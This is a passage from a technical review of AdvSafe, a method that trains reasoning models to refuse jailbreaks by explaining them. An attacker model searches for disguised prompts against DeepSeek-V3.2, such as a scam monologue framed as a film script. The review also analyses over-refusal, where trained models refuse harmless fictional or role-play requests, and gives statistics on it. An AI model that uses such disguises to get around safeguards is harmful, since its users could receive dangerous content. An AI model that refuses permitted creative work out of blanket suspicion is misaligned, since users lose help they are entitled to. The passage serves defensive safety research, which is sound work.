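These numbers suggest that the target, DeepSeek-V3.2, was easy to break. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly found that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. However, a lenient scorer would also produce these numbers. When Shen and colleagues raised the threshold to a perfect 10, 978 seeds still succeeded within the budget. They inspected answers near the 8.5 mark by hand and report that those above it were clearly harmful, but they give no count. In either case, the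 argument for using attacks that beat a strong model is weaker than it sounds, because an attack that beats V3.2 in three tries might fail against a better-defended model.

### Explaining each attack

In the second stage, a teacher model receives the successful prompt $x^*$ and a notice that it is a jailbreak. The teacher has to name the harm hidden in the prompt, explain how the prompt tries to get past a model's safety training, and work out the steps that lead to a firm refusal. It then writes the refusal, with nothing else in the final answer. The teacher is a reasoning model, so its analysis appears in its reasoning trace, and Shen and colleagues store the trace $r_i$ and the refusal $y_i$ beside the attack:

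$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i^*,\, r_i,\, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{1000}.$$

The student trains on these triples with supervised fine-tuning but does not see the teacher's instructions. It has to produce the teacher's analysis from the attack alone, without the warning the teacher received.

Naming the harm and explaining the disguise closely match the first three parts of threat comprehension. The fourth part, letting that understanding decide the answer, is missing because the teacher's instructions ask for the steps that lead to a refusal and leave no room for a partial answer. All 1,000 examples end in a refusal, and none begins with a harmless prompt.

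The teacher's account of why an attack worked is also partly a guess, because it sees the successful prompt but not the target's reply, the scorer's comments or the earlier failed attempts. Comparing a failed attempt with the successful one would give good evidence of which change mattered. The algorithm records the failed attempts during the search but doesn't pass them to the teacher.

Shen and colleagues describe no quality check on the explanations. The algorithm adds each triple to the dataset as soon as the teacher writes it. Wang and colleagues discarded about 94% of R1's traces because GPT-4o gave them less than full marks for safety, use of the right policy or sound reasoning.

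### One model in four roles

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the attacker, target, scorer and teacher, and its weights never change. Shen and colleagues call the two stages a game, but the attacker improves only by reading its earlier attempts at the same seed, and it starts afresh with the next one. Co-training would update an attacker and a defender against each other's current versions, whereas AdvSafe's pipeline runs once and produces a file of examples. The student is trained only afterwards, so every attack it trains on is a transferred attack, prepared against V3.2.

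Because the same model is both the attack target and the teacher, the teacher always explains attacks that have just succeeded against it, as the method's rationale requires. V3.2 gave a harmful answer to $x^*$, but it could explain what was wrong with the prompt once the instructions called it a jailbreak. So it already had much of the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it without a warning. AdvSafe trains the student to do this analysis without the warning.

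The drawback is that all four roles share the same blind spots. If V3.2 doesn't classify some kind of content as harmful, the scorer scores it low, the attacker turns to something else, and the teacher never explains that harm. If V3.2 wrongly classifies an answer as harmful, the teacher explains the danger of a prompt that produced a harmless answer. The choice of teacher also matters, since a student that learned from a large Qwen model ended up much less safe.

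### A fraud inside a film script

Shen and colleagues print two examples in full. In one, the attacker claims to be co-writing a crime thriller film and asks for a monologue in which a character explains how he cheats people on freelance work platforms, with accurate detail and no warnings.

The teacher's trace is about 140 words long and opens with "Hmm, this is a concerning request wrapped in creative writing." The teacher identifies both the harm (practical knowledge for committing real crimes) and the disguise (a story with an artistic purpose). It reasons that harmful content stays harmful inside fiction and concludes that a model should refuse without engaging with the premise. The final answer declines to give step-by-step instructions for crime, even within a story, and offers help with a different creative idea.

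This explanation describes the request correctly and is much better than a refusal that reacts to the word "scams". But the teacher barely explains why the disguise might work, writing only that the story helps the request evade safety filters. The teacher also doesn't mention that most people who ask for a crime scene are writing one, or consider the answer a real screenwriter would want, which is the monologue with the method left vague.

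The trace also contains a mistake that comes from the pipeline. The teacher writes that the user wants it to analyse a jailbreak prompt, which is what its instructions asked for, but the student is given only a request for a film monologue. The fault is worse in the other printed example, a role-play about dangerous weight loss, where the teacher copies out the headings of its instructions and includes a reminder to output only the refusal. Shen and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 traces have this fault.

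A student that learns from such text may come to treat a user's message as a sample submitted for analysis. That could make it safer against attacks, since it would start from suspicion, but also worse at helping an honest screenwriter.

The student may copy the teacher's wording as well as its reasoning. Shen and colleagues gave their main student model a prompt that asks for harmful instructions as part of a novel, and compared how its trace began before and after training. Before training, the model started to work out how to help. Afterwards it began, "Hmm, this is a complex request wrapped in a philosophical framing." This is almost the teacher's opening line from the film-script example, with the description of the framing changed. The new description is accurate, so the student has at least learned when the line applies.

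Shen and colleagues also calculated attribution scores, which estimate how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output. The words that set up the fiction scored highly in both the untrained and the trained model. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the story deceived the untrained model and that the trained model recognized the deception. The scores can't distinguish these two cases, because they measure how much a word influenced the output, not how the model interpreted it. Only the text the models wrote shows the difference, and the comparison uses a single prompt.

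### The data and the training run

The reasoning traces in the dataset have a mean length of 205 tokens, a median of 203 and a standard deviation of 40. Only 1% are longer than 332 tokens. The film-script trace is therefore fairly typical in length, while the weight-loss trace, at more than 400 words, is among the longest. The traces total about 205,000 tokens.

The attacks resemble one another more than the seeds do. Shen and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the texts in a collection repeat each other's phrases, so a lower score means more variety. The STAR-1 seeds scored 0.19, a sample of 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts scored 0.25, and the finished attacks scored 0.43. They had expected the rise because the attacker draws on a fixed set of strategies, and they think enough variety remains to keep the student from memorising templates. Still, the dataset covers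 many harms but far fewer ways of disguising them.

Shen and colleagues trained the students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to it,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension $r$. Shen and colleagues set $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but its correction has only 128,000 numbers to learn.

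Each student went through the data five times in batches of eight, for 625 updates, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Training took 20 to 60 minutes per model on one GPU, not counting the search for attacks. That search averaged about three tries per seed and required roughly 3,000 answers from the target and as many calls to the scorer, plus the attacker's own turns. Shen and colleagues share the attack data and the attacker's prompts only with researchers who accept rules on their use.

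### Results on the main model

Shen and colleagues compared AdvSafe with five other methods on their main student model, a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate built on Alibaba's Qwen. Three of the methods were DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1. The other two were SafePath, which trains on a brief safety cue at the start of the trace, and ThinkSafe, in which the student writes its own traces. SafePath used 400 examples and every other method used 1,000. In the table, the benchmark columns give attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives mean accuracy on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

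| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | AdvBench | Average attack success | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.75 | 67.09 | 54.20 | 65.77 | 66.70 | 64.73 |
| SafeChain | 85.00 | 75.08 | 46.05 | 75.96 | 70.52 | 62.52 |
| SafePath | 79.00 | 62.94 | 54.10 | 65.38 | 65.35 | 61.66 |
| STAR-1 | 65.00 | 47.60 | 33.10 | 41.73 | 46.86 | 57.40 |
| ThinkSafe | 48.00 | 28.75 | 20.70 | 27.88 | 31.33 | 62.34 |
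| DirectRefusal | 44.25 | 23.00 | 21.45 | 20.96 | 27.41 | 59.86 |
| AdvSafe | 14.25 | 6.07 | 4.40 | 1.92 | 6.66 | 65.17 |

AdvSafe cut the average attack success rate from 66.70% to 6.66%, compared with 27.41% for the best of the other methods. Reasoning accuracy was essentially unchanged. It rose by 0.44 points on average, which is less than the effect of a single AIME problem, because AIME has 30 problems and counts for a fifth of the average. Average accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by 0.28 points.

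STAR-1's 18 sources include HarmBench, so some of AdvSafe's seeds may also be test prompts. Shen and colleagues don't mention removing overlapping prompts. An overlap would make AdvSafe's HarmBench result look better than it should, but probably not by much. AdvSafe did worst on HarmBench, and the model trained on STAR-1's plain versions of the same requests still failed there 65% of the time.

The baselines are a bigger concern, because their figures depend heavily on how each team trained them. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the other four methods to the same model, also with LoRA. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained it on STAR-1, and on 1,000 SafeChain examples, by updating all of its weights. The table compares the three teams' rates of unsafe responses, all judged by Llama Guard. Wang and colleagues' figures are 100 minus their published safety rates.

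| Training and benchmark | Shen and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, StrongREJECT | 67.09 | 63.58 | 63.9 |
| None, WildJailbreak | 54.20 | 53.15 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain, StrongREJECT | 75.08 | 54.63 | 33.2 |
| SafeChain, WildJailbreak | 46.05 | 45.85 | 36.4 |
| STAR-1, StrongREJECT | 47.60 | 47.92 | 1.0 |
| STAR-1, WildJailbreak | 33.10 | 48.75 | 12.4 |

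The teams report similar rates for the untrained model, and a fourth team's paper, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports 63.6% and 50.4% on the same two benchmarks. The rates differ more on HarmBench, where Shen and colleagues found 79.75% and Lee and colleagues found 56.98%. Shen and colleagues' judge read the reasoning trace as well as the answer, which could account for some of the difference. The two teams that used LoRA to train with STAR-1 also got similar rates on StrongREJECT, so Shen and colleagues don't seem to have put STAR-1 at a disadvantage. But when STAR-1's own creators updated all the weights, the StrongREJECT rate fell to 1.0%, lower than AdvSafe's 6.07%.

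AdvSafe still leads on WildJailbreak, at 4.40% against 12.4% for STAR-1. Wang and colleagues used only 250 prompts, but the gap is about twice the margin of error. The pattern fits the training data, since STAR-1 consists of plain requests like those in StrongREJECT, while AdvSafe consists of disguised ones like those in WildJailbreak. AdvSafe's advantage over STAR-1 is therefore much smaller than the main comparison suggests, and is in handling disguised requests. Updating all the weights might improve AdvSafe too, but Shen and colleagues trained it only with LoRA.

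They also didn't test for over-refusal, which is the largest gap in their evidence. Lee and colleagues found that DirectRefusal, the strongest competing method in the main comparison, led the same 7-billion-parameter model to refuse 43.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The model refused 1.2% of them with no added training and 0.4% with ThinkSafe training.

AdvSafe is at particular risk of teaching models to refuse harmless requests because its data contains no harmless prompts. STAR-1 has the same limitation, and Wang and colleagues found that two models trained on it gave a normal answer to only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data raised that figure to 78.1% but lowered safety by 3.7 points. AdvSafe's student models might also refuse whenever a prompt mentions a novel or a role. Shen and colleagues' reasoning benchmarks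 can't detect this problem, because mathematics problems don't resemble jailbreaks.

### Results on all eight models

Shen and colleagues applied the same 1,000 examples to four R1 distillates and four Qwen3 models. The table gives attack success as a percentage, averaged over the four safety benchmarks. The last two columns give the change in reasoning accuracy, in percentage points, with and without AIME.

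| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | HarmBench after | Accuracy change | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillate, 1.5B | 79.2 | 27.8 | 44.8 | +2.7 | +2.6 |
| R1 distillate, 7B | 66.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| R1 distillate, 8B (Llama) | 62.2 | 10.1 | 34.8 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| R1 distillate, 14B | 56.9 | 20.6 | 42.0 | +4.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.9 | 10.4 | 25.0 | −6.1 | −7.6 |
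| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.1 | 7.1 | 21.5 | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.9 | 3.8 | 12.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 3.2 | 9.0 | +0.5 | −1.8 |

Attack success fell sharply on every model, but the main student had the best results of the R1 distillates. The 14-billion-parameter distillate, twice its size, still gave harmful responses to 42% of HarmBench's prompts after training. The two larger Qwen3 models reached the lowest rates overall, partly because they started much lower. Before training, they gave harmful responses to only 7% of StrongREJECT's prompts and about 1% of AdvBench's, so nearly all of their improvement came on HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

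Averages that include AIME make the effect on reasoning look better than it was. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on AIME, or six more problems out of 30, and barely changed elsewhere. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on AIME but lost 4.1 on GSM8K. GSM8K has more than 1,000 school math problems, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance.

Safety training clearly reduced the capabilities of the smallest Qwen3 models. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 72.93% to 62.47% on GSM8K, from 66.40% to 57.60% on MATH-500, and from 33.94% to 27.43% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects. Qwen3-1.7B lost 5.2 points on MATH-500 and 4.0 on GSM8K.

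Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to a mismatch in style. Traces from a DeepSeek teacher are close in style to the R1 distillates' own reasoning, while Qwen3 models have to adapt to them. Huang and colleagues suspected the same mismatch between SafeChain and an R1 distillate. Size must also play a part, because Qwen3-4B lost much less than Qwen3-0.6B on the same traces. Lee and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-0.6B lost 5.1 points of reasoning accuracy after training on SafeChain and 3.3 after STAR-1, but only 1.0 after training on its own traces.

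### A second judge

All of these attack success rates rely on Llama Guard's judgments. Jiang and colleagues compared Llama Guard with human labels on 272 responses from six reasoning models, after excluding 88 that the labellers couldn't classify. It agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, the most of any of the four automated judges. An error rate near 12% can't explain a fall from 66.70% to 6.66%, but it is larger than the final rate, so that rate's exact value means little.

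Shen and colleagues therefore had a second judge, built on a DeepSeek model, label the main student's 400 HarmBench responses after AdvSafe training. This check is not fully independent because a DeepSeek model also wrote the refusals the student learned to imitate.

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard flagged 62 of the 400 responses and the second judge flagged 49, but both flagged only 36 of the same responses. The judges agree on 361 responses, or 90.25%. Because most responses are safe, two judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would still agree about 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is about 0.59. Both judges put the trained model's failure rate between 12% and 16%, but they often disagree about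 which responses failed.

The improvement looks smaller under the second judge. Shen and colleagues took 252 prompts on which Llama Guard rated the untrained model's response unsafe and the trained model's response safe. The second judge also rated the trained model's response safe on 246 of them, but it rated the untrained model's response unsafe on only 146 of those 246. On the other 100, it rated both responses safe. Shen and colleagues checked some of these by hand and think the second judge has a higher threshold for rating a response unsafe.

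Under this stricter standard, the second judge flagged about 58% of what Llama Guard called unsafe, both among these 252 untrained responses and among the trained model's 62. If the same held for all the untrained responses, the HarmBench rate under this standard would be about 47% before training and 12% after, compared with 79.75% and 14.25% in the main results. Training would still reduce the rate by a factor of about four, instead of almost six.

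The audit's counts don't quite match the main results. Llama Guard's count of 62 unsafe responses is 15.5% of 400, but the published rate of 14.25% corresponds to 57. The untrained model's rate of 79.75% means that 319 of its responses were unsafe. If only 62 were unsafe after training, at least 257 must have changed, but the audit reports 252. Shen and colleagues don't explain either difference. The audit probably used a different set of responses or labels from the main table, but both differences are too small to affect the overall result.

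## Is it the explanation that makes the model safer?

By either judge's count, AdvSafe's examples made the main student model much safer. That doesn't settle why. Shen and colleagues credit the explanations, and their argument has three premises:

1. The teacher's traces describe how the attacks work.
2. A student trained on these traces learns what they describe, and not only surface features of the prompts.
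3. This learning is the reason the student gives fewer harmful answers.

The conclusion depends on all three. If the traces were accurate but the student learned only to refuse any request set in a novel, its attack success rate would still fall, even though it understood threats no better than before.

There is little evidence on whether the traces are accurate. The paper has no quality check on them and doesn't test whether the trick identified in a trace is the one that made the attack succeed. This would be easy to test by sending the prompt to V3.2 again without that trick. If the attack still succeeded, the explanation would be wrong.

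The other two premises are better supported, mostly by ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes.

### Leaving out parts of the explanation

Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate on the same 1,000 successful attacks with five different targets. One target was the teacher's refusal alone, and another was the full trace with the refusal. The other three were traces that each omitted one part: the hidden harm, the disguise, or the reasoning towards a refusal (the "defence"). The table gives attack success rates and accuracy on school mathematics, in percent.

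| Training target | HarmBench | Average attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.75 | 66.70 | 81.96 |
| Refusal alone | 80.00 | 62.64 | 82.64 |
| Trace without the harm | 53.50 | 33.77 | 85.82 |
| Trace without the disguise | 53.00 | 30.11 | 85.22 |
| Trace without the defence | 52.75 | 33.62 | 84.31 |
| Full trace | 14.25 | 6.66 | 85.44 |

The prompts and training settings were the same each time, so any differences beyond chance variation between runs must come from the text the student learned to write. Refusals alone barely helped, while full explanations lowered the average by a further 56 points. This is the best evidence for the argument.

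There is also a reason to expect a trace to teach more than a refusal does. The training loss on one example splits into two terms:

$$-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

A student can make the term for the answer $y$ small by refusing every prompt. That doesn't work for the trace $r$, because the traces name different harms, and the student has to identify the harm in the prompt to predict those words. Consistent with this, another team found in *RAJ-PGA* (2025) that reasoning models trained only on the answers in a safety dataset resisted malicious requests better than models without this training, but less well than models also trained on the reasoning.

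Shen and colleagues also varied the prompts. When the teacher explained the plain STAR-1 requests instead of the attacks built from them, the student's average attack success rate was about 14 points higher, at roughly 21%. They attribute the difference to richer explanations, but training on disguised prompts also gives the student practice on the kind of prompt in WildJailbreak, and the comparison can't separate the two benefits. It also implies that about three-quarters of AdvSafe's improvement (46 of 60 points) doesn't depend on the attacks. Training on the same plain requests with STAR-1's own traces left the rate at 46.86%, so in this set-up the teacher's way of explaining lowered the rate more than the attack search did.

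The last ablation varied the number of examples. The student was already far safer than the untrained model with 250 examples. Attack success fell further on most benchmarks with 500 and then 1,000, and accuracy on GSM8K held up. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the explanations matters more than their number. But a model can also learn a simple habit from few examples, and 50 were enough in Yong and Bach's retraining. AdvSafe's result may also partly reflect the length of training, since five passes through 250 examples give only about 156 updates, compared with 625 for the full set.

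### Three parts with nearly the same effect

Shen and colleagues don't raise the objections that follow. They are inferences from the paper's figures and printed examples, and from other teams' experiments.

The three parts of an explanation must depend on one another, and the paper calls them complementary. The whole trace gives a benefit of 55.98 points (62.64 − 6.66). Leaving out the harm loses 27.1 points, the disguise 23.5 and the defence 27.0. These losses total about 77.5 points, but they should add up to 55.98 if each part taught the student something separate. The student doesn't need all three parts to benefit, though, because leaving one out returned it only about halfway to 62%. On HarmBench, the three incomplete versions differ by only three prompts out of 400.

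A cause common to all three versions would explain this pattern more naturally. Removing any part shortens the trace and may leave it disjointed, and the student may be sensitive to that. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity outside safety. Models learned to solve problems from worked solutions, and deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. The students also copied the style of reasoning without its function. Over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Wait", with nothing before it to reconsider.

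Explaining the disguise most distinguishes AdvSafe from earlier methods, yet leaving out that explanation hurt results the least, and the difference of about 3.5 points may be due to chance. Complete explanations of plain requests, which have hardly any disguise to explain, did better (about 21%) than explanations of attacks that left out the disguise (30.11%). A complete trace therefore seems to matter more than information about the disguise.

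### Refusals with something in the trace

A student trained on refusals alone never learns what to write in its trace, so comparing refusals with explanations also compares training without a trace to training with one. DirectRefusal, whose fixed thought contains no information about the request, scored 27.41% in Shen and colleagues' main comparison, lower than any of the incomplete explanations. But the explanations preserved the main student's reasoning accuracy, while DirectRefusal reduced it. DirectRefusal also lowered accuracy by 15.16 points on the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillate that Huang and colleagues tested.

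The closest test of whether the content of the explanation matters is by Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained four reasoning models, one of them the same 7-billion-parameter distillate, on 1,000 harmful prompts in known jailbreak templates and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. Only the responses to the harmful prompts varied:

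- a fixed refusal after an empty trace;
- a checklist trace, in which GPT-4o compares the request with eight categories of harm;
- a short trace by GPT-4o about the request's safety;
- a long trace by R1, written under instructions to assess the risk and refuse without wavering.

They then tested each model on 50 AdvBench questions, both as written and after two kinds of automated rewriting. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

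| Model | No training | Empty trace | Checklist | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillate, 7B | 63.3 | 63.3 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| R1 distillate, 8B (Llama) | 60.0 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| R1 distillate, 32B | 52.0 | 26.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, training on refusals with an empty trace had no effect, much like training on refusals alone in AdvSafe's ablation. Checklist traces reduced attack success to 4.0%. Results for the checklist, short and long traces differed by at most five answers out of 150, which is well within chance. For this model, the trace had to contain some judgement about safety, but a detailed analysis added no measurable benefit.

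Qwen3-14B was safest with an empty trace, but its coding benchmark score fell from 63.9 to 25.9. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Qwen3-0.6B, where stripping the reasoning from the training refusals lowered the average harmful rate from 29.6% to 27.0% and reasoning accuracy by two points. AdvSafe's ablation used only an R1 distillate, the type of model on which refusals with an empty trace work worst, so the gap between refusals and explanations might be much smaller on the Qwen3 students.

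Zhang and colleagues did find one way that content matters. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on R1's ordinary safe responses, attack success fell only to 38.0%. In many of those traces, R1 rejected the harmful request but wavered over the harmless-looking frame around it, such as whether to adopt a persona. Removing traces with any of the other faults they had identified made no difference. Removing the wavering traces as well cut attack success from 45.0% to 21.0%. This fits a modest version of AdvSafe's argument, because a model that recognises the frame as a disguise has no reason to waver over it. It fits equally well with the idea that students copy the firmness of their teacher's responses, since AdvSafe's teacher was instructed to work towards a firm refusal.

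### A habit of suspicion

Because every AdvSafe example ends in a refusal and the teacher knew that each prompt was an attack, the traces never show a model deciding whether to help. Let $Y$ be the decision to refuse or help and $F$ any feature of the prompt, such as its harm or its fictional frame. The information that $F$ carries about $Y$ in the training data is

$$I(F; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F) = 0,$$

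because $Y$ never varies and its entropy $H(Y)$, the uncertainty about it, is zero. The data can teach a student to describe harm, but not which descriptions should lead to a refusal and which to an answer. The student has to rely on whatever it knew already.

The simplest habit the student could learn from such data is to start out suspicious, and its stock opening and the traces that repeat the teacher's instructions both suggest that it did. The habit can't be only a reaction to fictional framing, because the student trained only on disguised prompts yet gave harmful answers to just 1.92% of AdvBench's plain requests. How it treats harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is unknown.

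*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmless content in harmful training examples. Safety training pairs the whole example with a refusal, so the harmless part becomes a trigger too. In the models' activations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than the ones they answered. AdvSafe's training could have the same effect, since the harmless part of its examples is often a film or a novel.

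In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the distilled 7-billion-parameter model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts before safety training, 36.4% after training with STAR-1 and 41.2% after training with SafePath. Both trained versions always refused harmful requests stated directly, but refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. This is roughly what we would expect from models that were suspicious of prompts without understanding them.

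A good test should measure whether a model tells harmful and harmless requests apart, and not just how often it refuses. Signal detection theory has a measure for this,

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate on harmful prompts}) - z(\text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that only becomes more suspicious refuses more of both kinds, and its $d'$ stays about the same.

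Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) report the rates needed to calculate $d'$ in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They applied six training methods, most of which rely on safety traces, to Qwen3-8B and tested it on deliberately hard harmful and harmless prompts. Every method lowered attack success, by 30 to 56 points, but also raised over-refusal, by 22 to 40 points. From their figures, $d'$ was about 0.43 before training and rose only with RAPO (0.78) and ThinkSafe (0.63). With STAR-1 it fell to 0.34, even though attack success dropped from 86.9% to 41.0%. The ThinkSafe model refused 44.6% of the harmless prompts, whereas the version that Lee and colleagues tested on XSTest, with a different student, refused almost none. A low refusal rate on XSTest alone would therefore not rule out over-refusal with AdvSafe.

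### What the trace does when the model answers

Even if the explanations taught the student something real, the explanation it writes for a new prompt may not be what makes it refuse. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether four open models would refuse, based on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one prompt that a model refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked the pair correctly 84–95% of the time. A version given only the token itself did little better than chance.

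They also cut traces off after 20% of their length and sampled eight answers from each. If $q$ is the share of those answers that refuse, $4q(1-q)$ measures how unsettled the outcome still is, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when half refuse. The average was below 0.2, which corresponds to about 95% of the answers agreeing. Most apparent reversals in the traces had no measurable effect on the answer.

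AdvSafe's explanations could still have worked during training, by changing the student's state at the start of its trace. The student might also depend on its trace more than these models do. Training on another model's traces, as STAR-1 and a related method do, lowered the early prediction's accuracy score by about 0.11. AdvSafe also uses another model's traces, but no one seems to have tried the probe on its students. A simpler check would be to stop a student's trace after its suspicious opening sentence and make it answer. If it refused as often as with a full trace, the analysis that normally follows would have no effect on how often it refuses.

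The attribution scores in Shen and colleagues' saliency study can't settle whether the explanation makes the model safer, because they measure how much each word in the prompt influenced the output, not how the model interpreted it. The untrained model took 27 tokens to form its first stance, and the trained model took 13. When the untrained model wrote the word "experiment", the score for the same word in the prompt spiked. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had accepted the fictional premise, but simply copying the word from the prompt would produce the same spike. The trained model's first tokens drew heavily on the words that set up the fiction, and its attention then shifted to the harmful part of the request. That shift is better evidence of comprehension, but it would need to recur across many prompts.

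A measure from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, comes closer to the question, because it scores how much each word of a prompt affects the refusal itself:

$$\text{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\Big(\log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)}, r, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})\Big)\right|.$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the prompt with word $i$ masked, $A$ is the set of positions in the refusal, and the trace $r$ stays fixed. Applying this measure to AdvSafe's students could show whether words that set up a story affect refusals more than words that name the harm. The measure would also have to score the trace, because once the trace contains a decision to refuse, the refusal is likely whichever word is masked.

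### Experiments that would tell them apart

Understanding and suspicion both predict low attack success on all four of AdvSafe's safety benchmarks. Other experiments would separate them:

| Experiment | If the student learned how attacks work | If it learned to be suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Test it on harmless requests in the same fictional frames | It helps with nearly all of them | It refuses many of them |
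| Add such requests, with helpful answers, to the training data | Attack success stays low | Attack success rises |
| Train it on explanations swapped between prompts | Attack success stays high | Attack success falls about as far as with the right explanations |
| Train it on explanations that blame the wrong trick | Attack success stays high on disguised prompts | Attack success falls about as far as with the right explanations |

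Liu and colleagues have already trained models on harmless lookalikes. They began with ordinary safety fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter distillate, which raised its average over-refusal on three benchmarks from 1.67% to 48.67%. They then used their word scores to find which words in each harmful request most affected the refusal, had GPT-4o write a harmless request containing the same words, and added these requests with helpful answers to the training data. Over-refusal fell to 28.00%, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 15.2% to 24.0%, so some of the original safety against disguised prompts had probably come from suspicion. Their full method, which uses reinforcement learning, gave a better result. Over-refusal fell from 74.33% to 31.00%, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose only from 0% to 2.8%. Models can apparently learn much of the distinction between harmful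 requests and harmless lookalikes if the training data contains both.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar use of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which have the role-play and hypothetical framing of jailbreaks. The researchers sampled four responses to each prompt and kept one that wasn't a refusal as the training target. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, nearly every prompt would have had at least one usable response, but only 91% did. The model must have refused the remaining prompts, about 9%, all four times, which suggests that something specific in them triggers refusal.

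No study seems to have trained a model on swapped or false safety explanations. Zhang and colleagues came closest with their checklists, which are accurate but contain little about any particular attack. The experiment would take little work with AdvSafe, because training a student takes an hour at most and the attacks already exist.

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), researchers instead changed a step in the reasoning trace while the model was answering and tracked an internal safety signal through later steps. In hard cases, the signal changed for many steps and the altered reasoning affected the outcome, while in others the change registered internally but did not affect the outcome. A test with false explanations should therefore report plain and disguised prompts separately, since an average could hide an effect that appears only on the disguised ones.

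## Whether the understanding is the model's own or a teacher's

Shen and colleagues call the ability that AdvSafe teaches "intrinsic threat comprehension". Researchers use "intrinsic", and words like "internal" and "latent", for two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of what harm an attack aims at and why its disguise works. The other is knowledge the model already has before safety training, whether or not it uses it. A teacher could give a model the first kind by explaining why a crime novel is good cover for a phishing email. A model with the second kind might already know that a phishing email is dangerous wherever it appears, but write one anyway because nothing prompted it to check.

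AdvSafe aims to teach the model about the attack, using knowledge from DeepSeek-V3.2. ThinkSafe aims to draw out what the student already knows by having it write its own training traces. Training needs an outside source of knowledge, such as a stronger model, only if the student lacks that knowledge. Otherwise, training only has to make the student use what it knows.

Two other methods fall between these. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* introduces SInternal, which trains a student to judge its own answers. Safe Trigger, proposed by Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, trains a student to review its own reasoning before it answers. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they supply from outside, from most to least.

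| Method | What the student learns to write for a harmful prompt | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | A fixed thought and a refusal | The researchers |
| STAR-1 | A trace that applies a written policy, then a refusal | R1, with the policy in its prompt |
| SafeChain | A long trace and a safe answer | A large R1 model |
| AdvSafe | An explanation of the attack, then a refusal | DeepSeek-V3.2, told that the prompt is a jailbreak |
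| SInternal | A critique of an answer and a verdict on it | Claude Sonnet 4, judging the student's own answers |
| SafePath | A short safety cue | The researchers write the cue and the student writes the rest |
| Safe Trigger | A safety review between the trace and the answer | The student, asked to review its own trace |
| ThinkSafe | A trace and a refusal | The student, told that the prompt is harmful |

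### Rules and traces from outside

DirectRefusal requires no prior knowledge from the student, but its fixed thought doesn't teach the student about the harm. Small models trained this way can end up refusing most harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues found that DirectRefusal training raised Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 5.2% to 83.6%.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to reason through the relevant safety policy before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on traces of this reasoning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards answers for following the policy. OpenAI did not release the data, and Wang and colleagues built STAR-1 partly as a public version of the supervised step.

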